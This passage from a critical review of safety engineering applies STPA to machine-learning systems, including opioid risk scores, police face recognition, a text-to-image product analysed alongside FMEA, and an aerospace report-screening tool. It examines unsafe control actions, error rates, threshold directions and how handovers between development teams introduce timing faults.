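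The team drew seven main control loops, analysed two of them and found 13 UCAs. Four concern patient care, where the control action is the risk score. The most useful of these comes under "not providing". If the system supplies no score, the value defaults to zero, which is hazardous when the patient is susceptible to addiction. This entry specifies the context in which the missing score is hazardous, and the remedy is fairly obvious. A doctor who sees a zero cannot tell a low-risk patient from one the system never scored, so the screen should display the two differently.

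The other nine UCAs concern the development team's decisions about the problem and the data. This is the whole table, with the amount column split in two as the authors had it:

| Control action | Not providing | Providing | Wrong timing | Too few or too little | Too many or too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | N/A | H3, H5 | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| Define the objective function | N/A | All but H4 | N/A | N/A | N/A |
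| Select or omit datasets | N/A | All but H4 | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| Select or omit features | N/A | All but H4 | N/A | All but H4 and H5 | All but H4 and H5 |
| Normalise the data | N/A | H3, H5, H9 and H10 | N/A | H3, H5, H9 and H10 | H3, H5, H9 and H10 |

The objective function is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Features are the facts about each patient that the model receives, such as the number of pharmacies visited. Normalising data means putting values from different sources on a common scale.

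The cells in the authors' table contain only hazard numbers. Three of the five decisions have the same entry under "providing", which covers every hazard except a leaked score. This tells a developer only that a bad choice of data could cause almost any of the listed hazards, which the developer surely knew already. None of the nine UCAs includes a context, so inverting one produces a requirement such as "the team must not select datasets".

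Every timing cell reads "N/A", including the one for the risk score. The authors give no reason, but timing can matter. If a pharmacy reports a sale two days late, a patient who visits another pharmacy in the meantime gets a score that leaves the sale out. A team that finalizes its dataset shortly before doctors change their prescribing habits trains the model on patients unlike those it will score.

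The face-recognition case also gives reason to doubt those cells. When that team considered "define problem", it found hazards in not defining the problem and in defining it too late, but entered nothing under "providing". The prescription team had found a hazard only under "providing". For dataset selection, the prescription team filled one column and the face-recognition team filled all four. The systems differ, but defining the problem after building the model could cause harm in either one. Jatho and colleagues call STPA repeatable, yet four of the same people applied the same prompts to decisions of the same name and got very different answers, perhaps because they had become better at it.

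### A target that may work against the goal

The main finding of the prescription case is that the score's objective function differs from the programmes' stated goals, which are to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses. According to Jatho and colleagues, the score is meant to minimise drug diversion, which means illegally distributing or abusing prescription drugs, or using them for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Diversion is a sensible target only if reducing it saves lives.

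The authors suggest that it could do the opposite. A patient with a high score may lose a prescription, fail to find another doctor and turn to illegal drugs, which are more dangerous. The control loops also show why a doctor might refuse treatment that the patient needs. Doctors and pharmacists are under pressure from the combined scores of all their patients, so they have a reason to drop a patient with a high score whatever that patient's condition. The control structure therefore shows that a score officially meant only to inform doctors also controls them.

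The paper cites national statistics as evidence. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the states adopted monitoring programmes, while the rate of overdose deaths rose. This is compatible with the paper's suggestion but does little to support it, because illegally made fentanyl spread through the drug supply in the same years and could account for the rise by itself. The statistics also cover monitoring programmes in general, and by the paper's count only about half of these use a machine-learning score. A better test would compare states that introduced monitoring laws at different times, as Kilby (2016) did in *The economics of pain management* to study policies that make opioids harder to obtain.

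It is also not certain that diversion is the target. The team had to infer this from public documents, and state manuals describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which sounds closer to the stated goal than to diversion. The authors do not reconcile this description with the inference.

Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that others had already identified the mismatch, but write that their analysis raised it immediately, whereas the earlier work took substantial research. The comparison is hard to accept as it stands. The team used some of the recent research on these scores as source material, so one cannot tell how much of the finding came from STPA and how much from the reading. The table is no help, because its entry for the objective function does not mention diversion. A full entry might have read:

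- UCA: the development team makes diversion the target when patients who lose their prescriptions are likely to buy illegal drugs [H6, H8].
- Requirement: the development team must not make diversion the target when patients who lose their prescriptions are likely to buy illegal drugs.

To meet this requirement, the team would have to know what happens to patients after a doctor turns them away. The control structure would therefore need feedback from those patients, which a monitoring programme that records only prescriptions cannot supply.

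### Nine false alarms in ten

The paper also cites Kilby's error rates for models with the same datasets and features as the common commercial scores. Of the patients in the top 1% of scores, 11% were true positives, meaning they needed the intervention the score is meant to direct. The top 1% contained 37% of all true positives.

Suppose the score covers 100,000 patients. The top 1% is then 1,000 patients, of whom 110 need the intervention and 890 do not. If those 110 are 37% of all patients in need, about 297 patients need it in total, and the other 187 are among the 99,000 with lower scores.

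A doctor who picked 1,000 patients at random would find about three of the 297, so the model is far better than chance. It is still wrong about 89% of the patients it ranks as most at risk, mainly because the condition is rare. In a news article in the AI Incident Database, the economist Kilby says identifying a person's baseline risk of opioid addiction is "inherently going to be pretty difficult".

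The example also shows why "too many false positives" is a poor name for a hazard. The false positive rate is usually the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. Here that is 890 out of 99,703, or 0.9%, which looks excellent. The 89% is the share of flagged patients who do not have the condition, and this is the number that matters to a patient whose doctor has just seen a high score. A vendor could keep the false positive rate within a limit and still mislead doctors about most of the patients its model flags.

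Later tests of similar scores have also been discouraging. *Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring* (2026) reconstructed NarxCare, a widely used commercial score, from its technical specifications. Between 1% and 32% of the patients whom the reconstructed models flagged were true positives, against a reported benchmark of 75%. The vendor's own model may do better. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested a score from another company, Epic, in three health systems. It ranked patients well but had very low sensitivity, so it missed most of those who went on to have problems.

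Jatho and colleagues conclude that analysts should consider how often a system enters each hazardous state. This advice is sensible but goes beyond STPA, which assumes the worst case and does not account for frequency. The guide words can prompt a team to list "too many false alarms" as a problem, but Kilby's numbers came from building and testing models.

### Two control structures for one face-recognition system

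A police face-recognition system compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a database of photographs of known people and returns the most similar ones as candidates. Jatho and colleagues cite reports that more than 3,200 state and local agencies in the United States had used the technology by 2016. The FBI received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, almost 9,000 a month. When Jatho and colleagues wrote, no national standard governed how police used the results. Some agencies had trained teams who checked each match, while in others a single investigator with little or no training ran the searches.

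The team divided the losses into those that individuals suffer, such as physical harm or a lost job, and those that only a society can suffer, such as a loss of justice. It then listed 21 hazards (numbered 1 to 22, with no number 4), ranging from a wrongful warrant to out-of-date photographs.

The control structure has two sides, with the face-recognition algorithm at the bottom of both. The operational side covers the use of the system, and the development side covers how people build and maintain it. The authors analysed the development side. There the development team is the only controller, and it has three controlled processes, which are phases of the work:

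- problem framing and data decisions, with six control actions
- modelling decisions, with five
- deployment, observation and audit, with five.

Each phase of development can be treated as a controlled process, even though it is not a physical thing like a brake, because it produces something the team can inspect and correct. For example, a training run yields performance measures, and the team can change the objective function in response. Jatho and colleagues found it challenging to represent development this way, but doing so gave them short lists that people from different disciplines could understand.

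The paper uses a wrongful arrest to show how a development decision can affect police work. The development team defines success without considering what a false match does to an innocent person, so investigators have too much confidence in the results. The system returns someone who merely resembles the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and a judge issues a warrant. The paper says its analysis produces such scenarios "mechanically". The first steps follow from the tables, which link missing success measures to misplaced confidence and wrongful warrants. But no listed control action involves a witness, so the analysts must have added that step from what they knew about wrongful arrests.

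The 16 actions and four guide words give 64 prompts, and the paper lists 32 UCAs. Roughly 30 cells have entries, and several contain two faults, so the total depends on how one counts. Nearly every action has an entry under "not providing", but only two have one under "wrong timing": defining the problem after building the model, and selecting data too late.

Some of the empty timing cells would have been easy to fill. For example, one of the 16 actions is to test the system against release criteria. A team that chooses its criteria after seeing the test results can always find some that the model passes, which is the same fault as defining the problem too late. A structure with one controller also has no handovers between teams, which cause many of the timing faults in a later case.

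### Choosing the photographs

Dataset acquisition is the only row with an entry for all four guide words.

| Guide word | Fault | Hazards, in the authors' list |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing | The team sets no criteria, so any photograph can enter | Nine, including false matches, tampering and mislabelled photographs |
| Providing | The criteria exclude photographs that the system needs | The perpetrator is not in the database; a person has too few photographs |
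| Wrong timing | The team applies the criteria too late, after unethical or illegal data have entered training | Mislabelled photographs, mismatched identities, undetected faces, feedback loops |
| Too low | The criteria are not restrictive enough | Unequal performance between demographic groups, tampering, framing an innocent person, mislabelled photographs, feedback loops |
| Too high | The criteria are too restrictive | The perpetrator is not in the database, too few photographs, false matches, missed matches, misplaced confidence |

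The guide words work well for this row because its decision has a default outcome if nobody makes it, a point after which it comes too late, and a scale from lax to strict.

The entry under "providing" is the weakest. It describes criteria that exclude too much, which is already the fault under "too high", and both its hazards are listed there too. A separate "providing" fault would be a criterion of the wrong kind. For example, a team might admit only police booking photographs because they are sharp and have reliable names. The database would then contain only people the police had arrested before, and every search would point to one of them, however strict or lax the team was about image quality.

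The timing entry is the best of the five, though it covers two different uses of photographs. The team uses some photographs to train the model to compare faces, and others are in the database that the police search. The team can delete an illegally obtained photograph from the database, and the next search will not return it. But deleting a photograph from the training set does not change a model already trained on it, so the team would have to retrain the model. "Too late" therefore means after training for the training photographs, and after the first search for the database photographs.

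The entry's hazards also don't match its text, which is about unethical and illegal data. None of the four concerns how anyone obtained a photograph. The list of losses includes privacy, and the nearest hazards are leaked identities and unauthorised use of the technology, neither of which is linked to this cell. The guide word apparently exposed a problem that the list of hazards did not cover. The right response is to add a hazard, which STPA allows at any stage. Without it, someone who traces the requirement back to its origin will conclude that it is meant to prevent labelling errors.

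### Update rates, tolerances and alarms

The authors also considered how often to update the database of faces, in addition to the conflict over whether to update it at all. Updating too rarely leaves out young people who have reached adulthood, but the authors see more opportunities for tampering, mislabelled photographs and mismatched identities if updates are too frequent.

The analysts treat setting the update policy and carrying out the updates as separate actions in separate phases. For the policy, they list only the danger of updating too rarely. They find the danger of updating too often later, when they consider carrying out the updates. The overlap between phases helped here because it gave them a second chance to notice a fault.

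Update frequency may be the wrong quantity to limit, even though "updates per year" is a clear scale. The team would gain more from a requirement on how carefully staff check new photographs than from a limit on how often they add them to the database. Suppose 12,000 new photographs arrive each year. With one update a year, a photograph waits six months on average before it enters the database, and with monthly updates it waits about two weeks. The staff have 12,000 photographs to check on either schedule, and a forged one is equally likely to get through if they check with equal care. Monthly updates do help an attacker who learns from failure, because a forger whose photograph is rejected in March can try a better one in April.

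Risk tolerance, the amount of error or harm that the team will accept, is harder to interpret. Jatho and colleagues write that setting it too high leads to nearly all the hazards that follow from not setting it. This is plausible, since a team that tolerates everything will never act. They add that setting it too low leads to false matches and missed matches, which is puzzling at first because one would expect a stricter team to have fewer errors.

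The likely explanation is that the two errors trade off. A team that tolerates almost no false matches has to make the system so strict that it misses real ones, and a team that tolerates almost no missed matches has to make it so lax that it returns innocent people. On this reading, the entry is correct but contains two UCAs, and a developer can use them only if the team states which error each tolerance applies to.

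The row on alert thresholds concerns the point at which a change in the deployed system's performance triggers an alarm or a correction. According to the paper, a threshold set too low risks alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because alarms are so frequent, and one set too high has the same effect as no threshold. That is right if the team monitors something bad, such as false matches per month, and the alarm sounds when the number rises above the threshold. The effects are reversed if the team monitors accuracy, because the alarm then sounds when the number falls below the threshold. An alarm set at 99% accuracy may sound every week, and one set at 60% may never sound.

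### Which way is "too low"?

The same problem has more serious consequences in the row on match thresholds, which links low values of both k and the threshold to missed matches and high values of both to false matches.

Face-recognition software typically turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how close two lists are. It can express the result as a distance, which is small for similar faces, or as a similarity, which is large for them. A team can then limit the candidates to the k closest photographs, those within a maximum distance, or those above a minimum similarity.

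Suppose a database holds five photographs. Their similarities to the probe are 0.84 for an innocent lookalike, 0.78 for the perpetrator, and 0.66, 0.52 and 0.31 for three strangers. Let the distance be one minus the similarity.

| Setting | Low value | Candidates returned | High value | Candidates returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, the number of candidates | 1 | The lookalike | 4 | The perpetrator and three innocent people |
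| Maximum distance | 0.20 | The lookalike | 0.50 | The perpetrator and three innocent people |
| Minimum similarity | 0.50 | The perpetrator and three innocent people | 0.80 | The lookalike |

Jatho and colleagues' entry is correct for k and for a maximum distance, but it is reversed for a minimum similarity. Elsewhere in the same paper they use the opposite direction, listing lax control of the confidence level as a hazard, with "low" as the lax setting.

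This mistake could lead an engineer who follows the safety analysis correctly to make the system more dangerous. An engineer who wants to reduce wrongful arrests and reads that too high a threshold causes false matches would sensibly lower the threshold. If the threshold is a minimum similarity, lowering it adds innocent people to the lists of candidates.

The settings also fail in different ways, which is a good reason to give each its own row. A system with a threshold can return nobody, but one that always returns k candidates does so even when the perpetrator is not in the database, and then every candidate is innocent. Any value of k is therefore hazardous in the context "when the perpetrator is not in the database", so this hazard belongs under "providing" rather than "too high".

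"Too low" therefore needs a named scale. A usable entry would be "the development team sets the minimum similarity below TBD when investigators treat a candidate as an identification [H12]", where H12 is a false match. Another solution is to name the scale after its effect so that the direction is clear, as the authors did when they described the criteria for photographs as "too restrictive" or "insufficiently restrictive".

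Jatho and colleagues calculate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify 5,400 people if police used it on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults. This assumes a 0.1% chance of error for each person searched for. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that any one stranger's photograph matches the probe, a single search of a database containing all those adults would return about 5,400 wrong faces.

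### What the analysts found hard

Jatho and colleagues find the ideas behind STPA easy to understand but the analysis challenging. They write that a team can spend considerable time on competing levels of abstraction and on different versions of the losses, hazards and control actions. They do not report how many hours they spent.

Their list of hazards shows the difficulty because it mixes software errors with their consequences. "Face not detected" is a software error, and a missed match is one of its results. A wrongful warrant is a legal event, and several people's decisions come between it and any software error. With all of these on one list, the entry for not setting a risk tolerance includes 15 of the 21 hazards. The authors advise using only as much detail as is needed to work out how to control a hazard. The handbook's limit of about seven to ten hazards would have forced them to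 follow this advice more closely.

They also had trouble deciding what to treat as a controller and what as a controlled process. Making the development team a single controller quickly settles this but hides who makes each decision. For example, the row on match thresholds covers "allowed / recommended" values. A vendor may recommend a value, a police agency may allow a range, and an investigator may choose within it. A requirement that "the development team must not set the minimum similarity below TBD" would not stop an investigator from lowering it after a search returns no candidates.

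Another difficulty is that machine-learning systems have no specification in the usual sense. As Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, engineers verify ordinary software by comparing its behaviour with a written description of what it should do. The nearest thing a machine-learning model has to such a description is its dataset together with its training objective. Nobody has written down which two photographs of faces should count as the same person, so an engineer has nothing to check a particular match against.

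STPA has one advantage here, because it starts from losses and can therefore analyse a model that has no requirements. Such a model cannot fail in Leveson's sense, however much harm it does. Jatho and colleagues argue that the analysis also creates "ersatz specifications", because each inverted UCA describes something the team must or must not do. The quality of these specifications depends on how well the analysts wrote the UCAs. An engineer can test almost nothing against "Not providing is hazardous", but can check a numerical minimum similarity for a stated context.

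The two analyses were done by overlapping teams, did not compare STPA with another method, and did not involve a developer who acted on the results. They therefore cannot establish the authors' conclusion that STPA gives developers a "proven methodical, repeatable and effective approach". The authors acknowledge that the failures they describe in face recognition were already well known. Jatho and Kroll, two of the authors, also contributed to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), an interview study in which 30 practitioners gave their first reactions to the method.

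Jatho and colleagues next planned to analyse a system that uses a large language model to moderate social media content, but they do not appear to have published that analysis. Jatho's doctoral dissertation, *Finding and Fixing Fragility in Machine Learning* (2023), came four months after the paper and combined the work on STPA with new defences for image classifiers against inputs altered to fool them. Its abstract does not mention content moderation.

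## A text-to-image product: several teams as controllers

A control structure with one controller cannot show what happens when one group of developers depends on another. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to a text-to-image system, which generates pictures from a written description called a prompt. It divides the developers into a responsible-ML team, which sets ethical and legal requirements, and a product team, which builds the product. The study, by researchers at McGill University and Google Research, also applies FMEA, an older method, to the system, so the two methods can be compared.

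Both methods found faults in the filters that screen data, prompts and pictures. STPA also found faults in how the two teams worked together, and the clearest of these was about timing.

### Six analyses by one lead author

The researchers chose three scopes, or parts of the system's life, and applied both methods to each:

- processing the training data, which turns large collections of captioned pictures into a dataset
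- integrating the model into a public demo, with one filter for prompts and another for pictures
- using the demo, where a film-maker generates pictures for a storyboard to show a client how a video will look.

The researchers interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models, for an hour each, and held workshops with 15 artists from six countries. Companies publish little about how they process training data, so for that part of the analysis the researchers used the data card (a public description of a dataset) for Google's model Parti. They had better access to developers than Jatho and colleagues, who worked from public documents. But they told the interviewees not to share anything confidential, and how a company's teams fail each other would often be confidential.

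The lead author carried out the analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each method took 10 to 12 hours per scope, so the six analyses took 60 to 72 hours, not counting the interviews, the workshops or the co-authors' time. The researchers used both methods in their original form, without adapting them to look for social or ethical harms.

### How FMEA scores a failure

FMEA starts from the components of a system or the steps of a process instead of from commands. The analyst lists the ways each one can go wrong, called its failure modes. The American car-industry association AIAG (2019) calls FMEA the industry's most commonly used risk analysis method. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck company Torc, presents a version for machine learning.

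For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect, the cause and any existing check that might detect the problem. The analyst then scores severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the team would probably not notice the failure. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which can be anything from 1 to 1,000:

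risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

One step in processing the training data is to filter out records that contain sensitive data. Rismani and colleagues give these scores for three of its failure modes:

| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody filters out the sensitive data | No requirement to filter it | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
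| The filter misses some sensitive data | Wrong threshold | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data | Wrong threshold | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The missing filter has the highest severity but the lowest risk priority number. A team that worked through the list by that number would deal with a dataset that is too small (112) before one that still contains all its sensitive records (80). The second number is low because the developers are supposed to check, before training, that someone has filtered the data. If a hurried team skipped that check, the detection score might rise from 2 to 8, which would raise the risk priority number to 320, the highest of the three.

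STPA avoids this problem, because a UCA stays on the list even if a safeguard would catch it. But STPA has no scores, so it doesn't help a team decide what to fix first.

Rismani and colleagues took their scoring scales from car-industry standards, but the industry has moved away from multiplying the scores. The joint handbook that AIAG and the German car-industry association published in 2019 replaces the risk priority number with a rating called action priority, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023).

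### The same number of findings

The two methods produced similar numbers of findings in each scope.

| Scope | What FMEA examined | Failure modes | What STPA examined | UCAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the training data | Six filtering steps | 22 | Four control actions | 22 |
| Integrating the model | Three models | 14 | Six control actions | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | Three steps of the film-maker's work | 11 | Three control actions | 9 |

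Each method has 47 entries, and each entry took the lead author about 40 minutes on average. Rismani and colleagues report more than 50 potential hazards and failures across the two methods. That is fewer than the 94 entries, presumably because many of them overlap, but they do not report how many do.

Such totals are a poor measure of coverage because an analyst can easily split one entry or merge two. The FMEA of the training data lists the same three failure modes for each of the six filters, which could fail to work at all, remove too little or remove too much. These account for 18 of the 22 failure modes, and the other four concern unintended behaviour.

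One of those four, among the study's most original findings, is that a filter meant to remove non-English text may also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. The STPA analysis also found this fault.

An earlier comparison found more disagreement between the methods. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another applied FMEA without seeing those results and found 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards. The counts differ because some STPA entries were broader.

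That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found, such as an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. Two of the 11 concerned interactions between components, but none of the eight did.

This result contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found. It is weaker evidence about which method is better, because the researcher who applied FMEA had 20 years of industry experience and the one who applied STPA had about five years in research. The study's risk priority numbers should also be read with caution, because the detection scale, as Sulaman and colleagues describe it, gives a failure the highest score when existing checks are most likely to catch it. Good checks therefore make a failure look more dangerous.

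In the text-to-image study, the same person led both analyses, using the same interviews and workshops. This removes the difference in experience, but anything the lead author learned from one method could have carried over to the other.

### Two teams and a filter

In the control structure for processing the training data, the responsible-ML team decides what a good dataset must contain and which ethical and legal rules apply. It passes these requirements to the product team, which develops the model. The product team in turn controls an automated filter that removes pictures and captions from the source collections. The researchers identified six control actions and analysed four:

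- set requirements for filtering the data
- set requirements for the dataset's properties
- design new filters
- select filter thresholds.

The responsible-ML team sets both kinds of requirement, and the product team designs the filters and selects the thresholds.

The analysis has three hazards: a dataset with low-quality text-image pairs, one with harmful content, and one that lacks diversity. Three hazards are much easier to follow than the 21 in the face-recognition analysis. But these three are broad, so it is not very surprising when a UCA leads to all of them.

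The teams have different roles when they integrate the model into the demo. The responsible-ML team sets thresholds for the prompt and picture filters, while the product team adjusts the model. The hazards are also different: a picture that does not match the prompt, no picture, and an unsafe picture.

Here are three of the UCAs, one from integration and two from data processing:

| Scope | Guide word | UCA | Hazards |
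|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Not providing | The responsible-ML team does not update the prompt filter's threshold for this product, so the old one remains | No picture; unsafe picture |
| Data processing | Providing | The product team designs a filter for non-English data that removes a large portion of the data | Low-quality pairs |
| Data processing | Too late | The responsible-ML team provides the filtering requirements too late in the process | All three |

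In the first UCA, nobody makes a decision, so a threshold that suited one product remains the default for another with different users. The researchers list the same fault for the picture filter but link it only to unsafe pictures. An old threshold can also be too strict and block pictures that users should receive.

The FMEA includes much the same fault. It lists a failure to block inappropriate prompts, caused by filters that nobody updates, with a risk priority number of 294.

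The UCA about the non-English filter is missing a link to the hazard about diversity. Suppose the source data contain 100 million captions, of which one million use a particular English dialect, and the filter wrongly removes 40% of the dialect captions and 1% of the others. It removes 1.39 million captions in total, about 1.4% of the data, so the dataset is still large but has lost 40% of its examples of the dialect.

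A team that monitors only how much data a filter removes would see nothing wrong. The FMEA relies on this check to detect excessive filtering by the sensitive-data filter. The analyst should therefore write separate UCAs for a filter that removes a large share of all captions and a filter that removes a large share of one group's captions.

### When one team waits for another

The third UCA, in which the filtering requirements arrive too late, has no counterpart in the FMEA. It leads to all three hazards because the product team needs the requirements to know what to remove and what to keep. As written, it does not specify what "too late" means. A fuller version would be:

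- UCA: the responsible-ML team provides the filtering requirements after the product team has begun to filter the data [all three hazards].
- Requirement: the responsible-ML team must provide the filtering requirements before the product team begins to filter the data.

*From Silos to Systems*, which reuses this case, adds loss scenarios that explain the delay. The responsible-ML team may have too many reviews to finish at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. The product team can also cause the delay by explaining late in the process what the product is for and who will use it, so the responsible-ML team has to guess or fall back on generic rules.

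Suppose the responsible-ML team finishes two reviews a week and has ten waiting. A product team that asks for requirements today will get them in about five and a half weeks. If it has to start filtering in three weeks, it will start without the requirements, even though both teams have worked at their normal speed and every filter works as designed.

The requirement above does not solve this, since the responsible-ML team cannot do five and a half weeks of work in three. The product team could ask earlier if it knew how long the queue was, and the responsible-ML team could reorder its reviews if it knew when each product team planned to start. The control structure should include both pieces of information as feedback.

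The company could also forbid any team from filtering data before it receives its requirements, but this would delay the product by two and a half weeks. Somebody with authority over both teams would have to accept that delay, and the control structure includes no such person. The researchers assumed that the responsible-ML team was in charge of the requirements. If a launch date always takes priority, that team has much less control than the diagram shows.

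Late actions are also harder to correct in some scopes than in others. The company can add a prompt filter to the demo at any time, but if it filters the data only after training, it has to retrain the model, as with the illegally obtained face photographs.

The FMEA came close to finding this fault, since its entry for unfiltered sensitive data lists a missing requirement as the cause. But its rows were the six filtering steps in Parti's data card, which don't include passing requirements from one team to another. An analyst who added "receive the requirements" as a seventh step would probably notice that they might come late.

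STPA made this easier because the analyst had to draw both teams, and the control actions between them, before applying the guide words. So much of its advantage here came from the control structure, not just the guide words.

The tables in the paper contain 19 distinct UCAs from all three scopes. Four have the type "too late", and they all involve somebody waiting for somebody else:

- The product team waits for filtering requirements.
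- The product team waits for new picture filters.
- The launch of the demo waits for new prompt filters.
- The film-maker waits for the client's requirements.

The face-recognition analysis had a single controller and only two timing entries. The systems and analysts also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the number of controllers.

The control structure for integration also showed missing feedback. The product team adjusts the model but does not see the results from the picture filter, which the responsible-ML team designed. The product team could therefore spend weeks improving the model's response to certain prompts without learning that the filter blocks most of the resulting pictures.

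### Too strict and too lax

Rismani and colleagues kept the handbook's columns, so wrong amounts appear under "providing". Seven of the 19 UCAs are of this type, and five of those concern an amount:

- a data filter that removes too much
- a prompt filter that blocks most of what users want to enter
- limits on the model that prevent users from creating the pictures they want
- a client's overly restrictive requirements
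- "inappropriate" filter thresholds.

The first four are all too strict, and the fifth is not specified as either too strict or too lax. None of the seven describes a filter that is too lax, although that is probably what most people would worry about in a picture generator. The researchers do mention filters that remove too little sensitive data, but those UCAs are not in the tables.

FMEA handled amounts more systematically. It has separate failure types for a function that does too little and one that does too much, so the analyst considered both for every data filter. The "too low / too high" column that Jatho and colleagues used would have prompted the same check in the STPA analysis.

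Only one of the 19 UCAs came from the handbook's duration column. In that UCA, a film-maker stops too soon after a few prompts produce disappointing pictures. The column suits prompting because prompting continues over time. To decide when to stop, the film-maker needs feedback on whether another attempt is likely to help.

Several other entries from the film-maker's scope may be misclassified. One is labelled "out of order" but describes a prompt whose words are in the wrong order. That guide word refers to the order of commands, so a single badly worded command belongs under "providing".

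Another entry, under "not providing", concerns a film-maker whose prompts the system blocks. In the handbook's terms, the film-maker gave the command and the system did not carry it out, so this belongs in step four. The researchers also treat the finished video as a controller of its viewers, because it may urge them to do something. But a video has no goals and makes no decisions, so it influences viewers rather than controlling them.

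These mistakes matter less than they might seem to, because the analyst still found the faults, and a team could act on most of them whatever column they were in. But the mistakes do suggest that the guide words are harder to apply to people and pictures than to brakes.

### Missing entries and untested predictions

Readers cannot check most of the data-processing results. The preprint's appendix has separate tables of UCAs for data processing and integration, but the same eight rows appear in both. All eight concern the demo's filters and model settings, so they belong to integration, where the researchers found 16 UCAs. Only two of the 22 data-processing UCAs appear in the paper, both in the main text. *From Silos to Systems* summarises the 22 but does not list them.

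The table for the film-maker's scope links UCAs to four hazards, but the text defines only three. The text defines H3 as a video that spreads false and harmful information, yet the table links a video that spreads misinformation to H4 instead. A reader therefore cannot tell what the table's links mean. The researchers may have taken the table from an earlier version with four hazards.

Rismani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. Four of them had used FMEA and STPA in training programmes or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The interviewees and artists supplied information but did not take part in the analyses. The study covers one case, and its results depend heavily on where the analysts draw the boundaries of each scope and whether they map the system correctly. The researchers also left out the model's architecture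 because they found it hard to divide into components or represent as a control structure.

They recommend that people who know a particular process well do its FMEA, and that people with a wider view of the teams and models do the STPA. They would start the STPA first, because a company can change a single step more easily than the relations between its teams. The advice is sensible, but the study did not test it.

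Validation is the hardest limitation to overcome, because an analyst cannot easily show that a predicted failure is right or that the list of predictions is complete. The researchers compared their findings with published work and found many of them already described there, such as adult-content filters that miss some of their targets. This supports the findings about filters but does little to confirm those about late requirements, because companies rarely publish accounts of their internal delays. For the same reason, a fault that is new to the literature may be familiar to everyone who works on such a product. A company could test its own list by recording the date of each UCA and later comparing the list with its incidents and missed deadlines.

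## A text-screening tool at the Aerospace Corporation: hazards the guide words do not reach

The four guide words apply to decisions, so they can miss a hazard that arises after a team has decided correctly. For example, a developer may order the right data removed, but the program that should remove it may do nothing. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a tool that searches the weekly reports of their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, for risks. The company is a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes. Crombie and Byrne counted more loss scenarios that arose after a correct decision than scenarios that began with an unsafe control action.

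### Two language models and a weekly report

Managers who deal with the company's customers write a report at the end of each week. The tool searches these reports for "enterprise risks", problems that could harm several customers, such as a shortage of consumables at a launch base. Each manager may see only one customer's part of such a problem.

The tool uses two language models:

- A sentiment model judges whether a paragraph is negative in tone, and the tool treats negative paragraphs as risks. The developers adapted an open-source model, XLNet, by training it on weekly reports with labels.
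- A similarity model, which learned without labels, compares the reports. If risks from different customers are at least 65% similar, the tool tags them as a potential enterprise risk for a person to review.

The 65% is a minimum similarity, so raising it would produce fewer tags. Crombie and Byrne do not explain the choice of number.

Crombie and Byrne's control structure contains people as well as models. The Corporate Chief Engineer's Office sponsored the tool, line managers write the reports, and tool designers select, train and evaluate the models. Crombie and Byrne identified 13 smaller control structures within this one, each with its own controller and feedback, and they show two in detail.

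### Managers who leave out bad news

One of the two concerns the hazard that managers do not record negative items. The sponsor is the controller, and its control action is to train managers to report problems. The controlled process is the managers' awareness and compliance, and the feedback is the number and sources of negative items.

This hazard arises before either model runs, so better models would not remove it. The tool is unusually sensitive to missing reports because it needs reports from at least two customers to find a match. Suppose two customers have the same supply problem, and each customer's manager independently has a 70% chance of reporting it. Both managers would report it only 49% of the time, so even two perfect models would miss about half of these problems.

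The feedback is less reliable than it looks, because the number of negative items may fall when customers have fewer problems or when managers stop mentioning them. Knowing the source of each item helps a little, since the sponsor can call a manager who has reported nothing negative for months. A better check would be to search the old reports for problems that have since come to light.

### A limit on false positives

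The other control structure concerns the sentiment model marking too many harmless paragraphs as risks (false positives). The model developer is the controller and sets the tuning criteria, including a required false positive rate. The training results are the feedback.

The company had faced this problem elsewhere. *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021) describes a tool for detecting cyberattacks on spacecraft and ground systems. The main consideration in its design was whether the alerts would make operators more or less efficient.

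The following table only illustrates how the four guide words could apply to the developer's limit on the false positive rate, because Crombie and Byrne do not print a table of UCAs.

| Guide word | Possible unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing | The developer sets no limit when reviewers have time for only a few items a week | Too many false positives |
| Providing | The developer makes the limit the only tuning criterion when real risks are rare | The tool overlooks an important risk |
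| Wrong timing | The developer sets the limit before anyone has chosen the similarity threshold | Both |
| Too low | The developer sets the limit below TBD% when managers describe serious problems in mild language | The tool overlooks an important risk |
| Too high | The developer sets the limit above TBD% when nearly all paragraphs are routine | Too many false positives |

The entry under "providing" describes the wrong kind of test, not the wrong amount of testing. A model that marks nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so it would pass the test without finding any risks.

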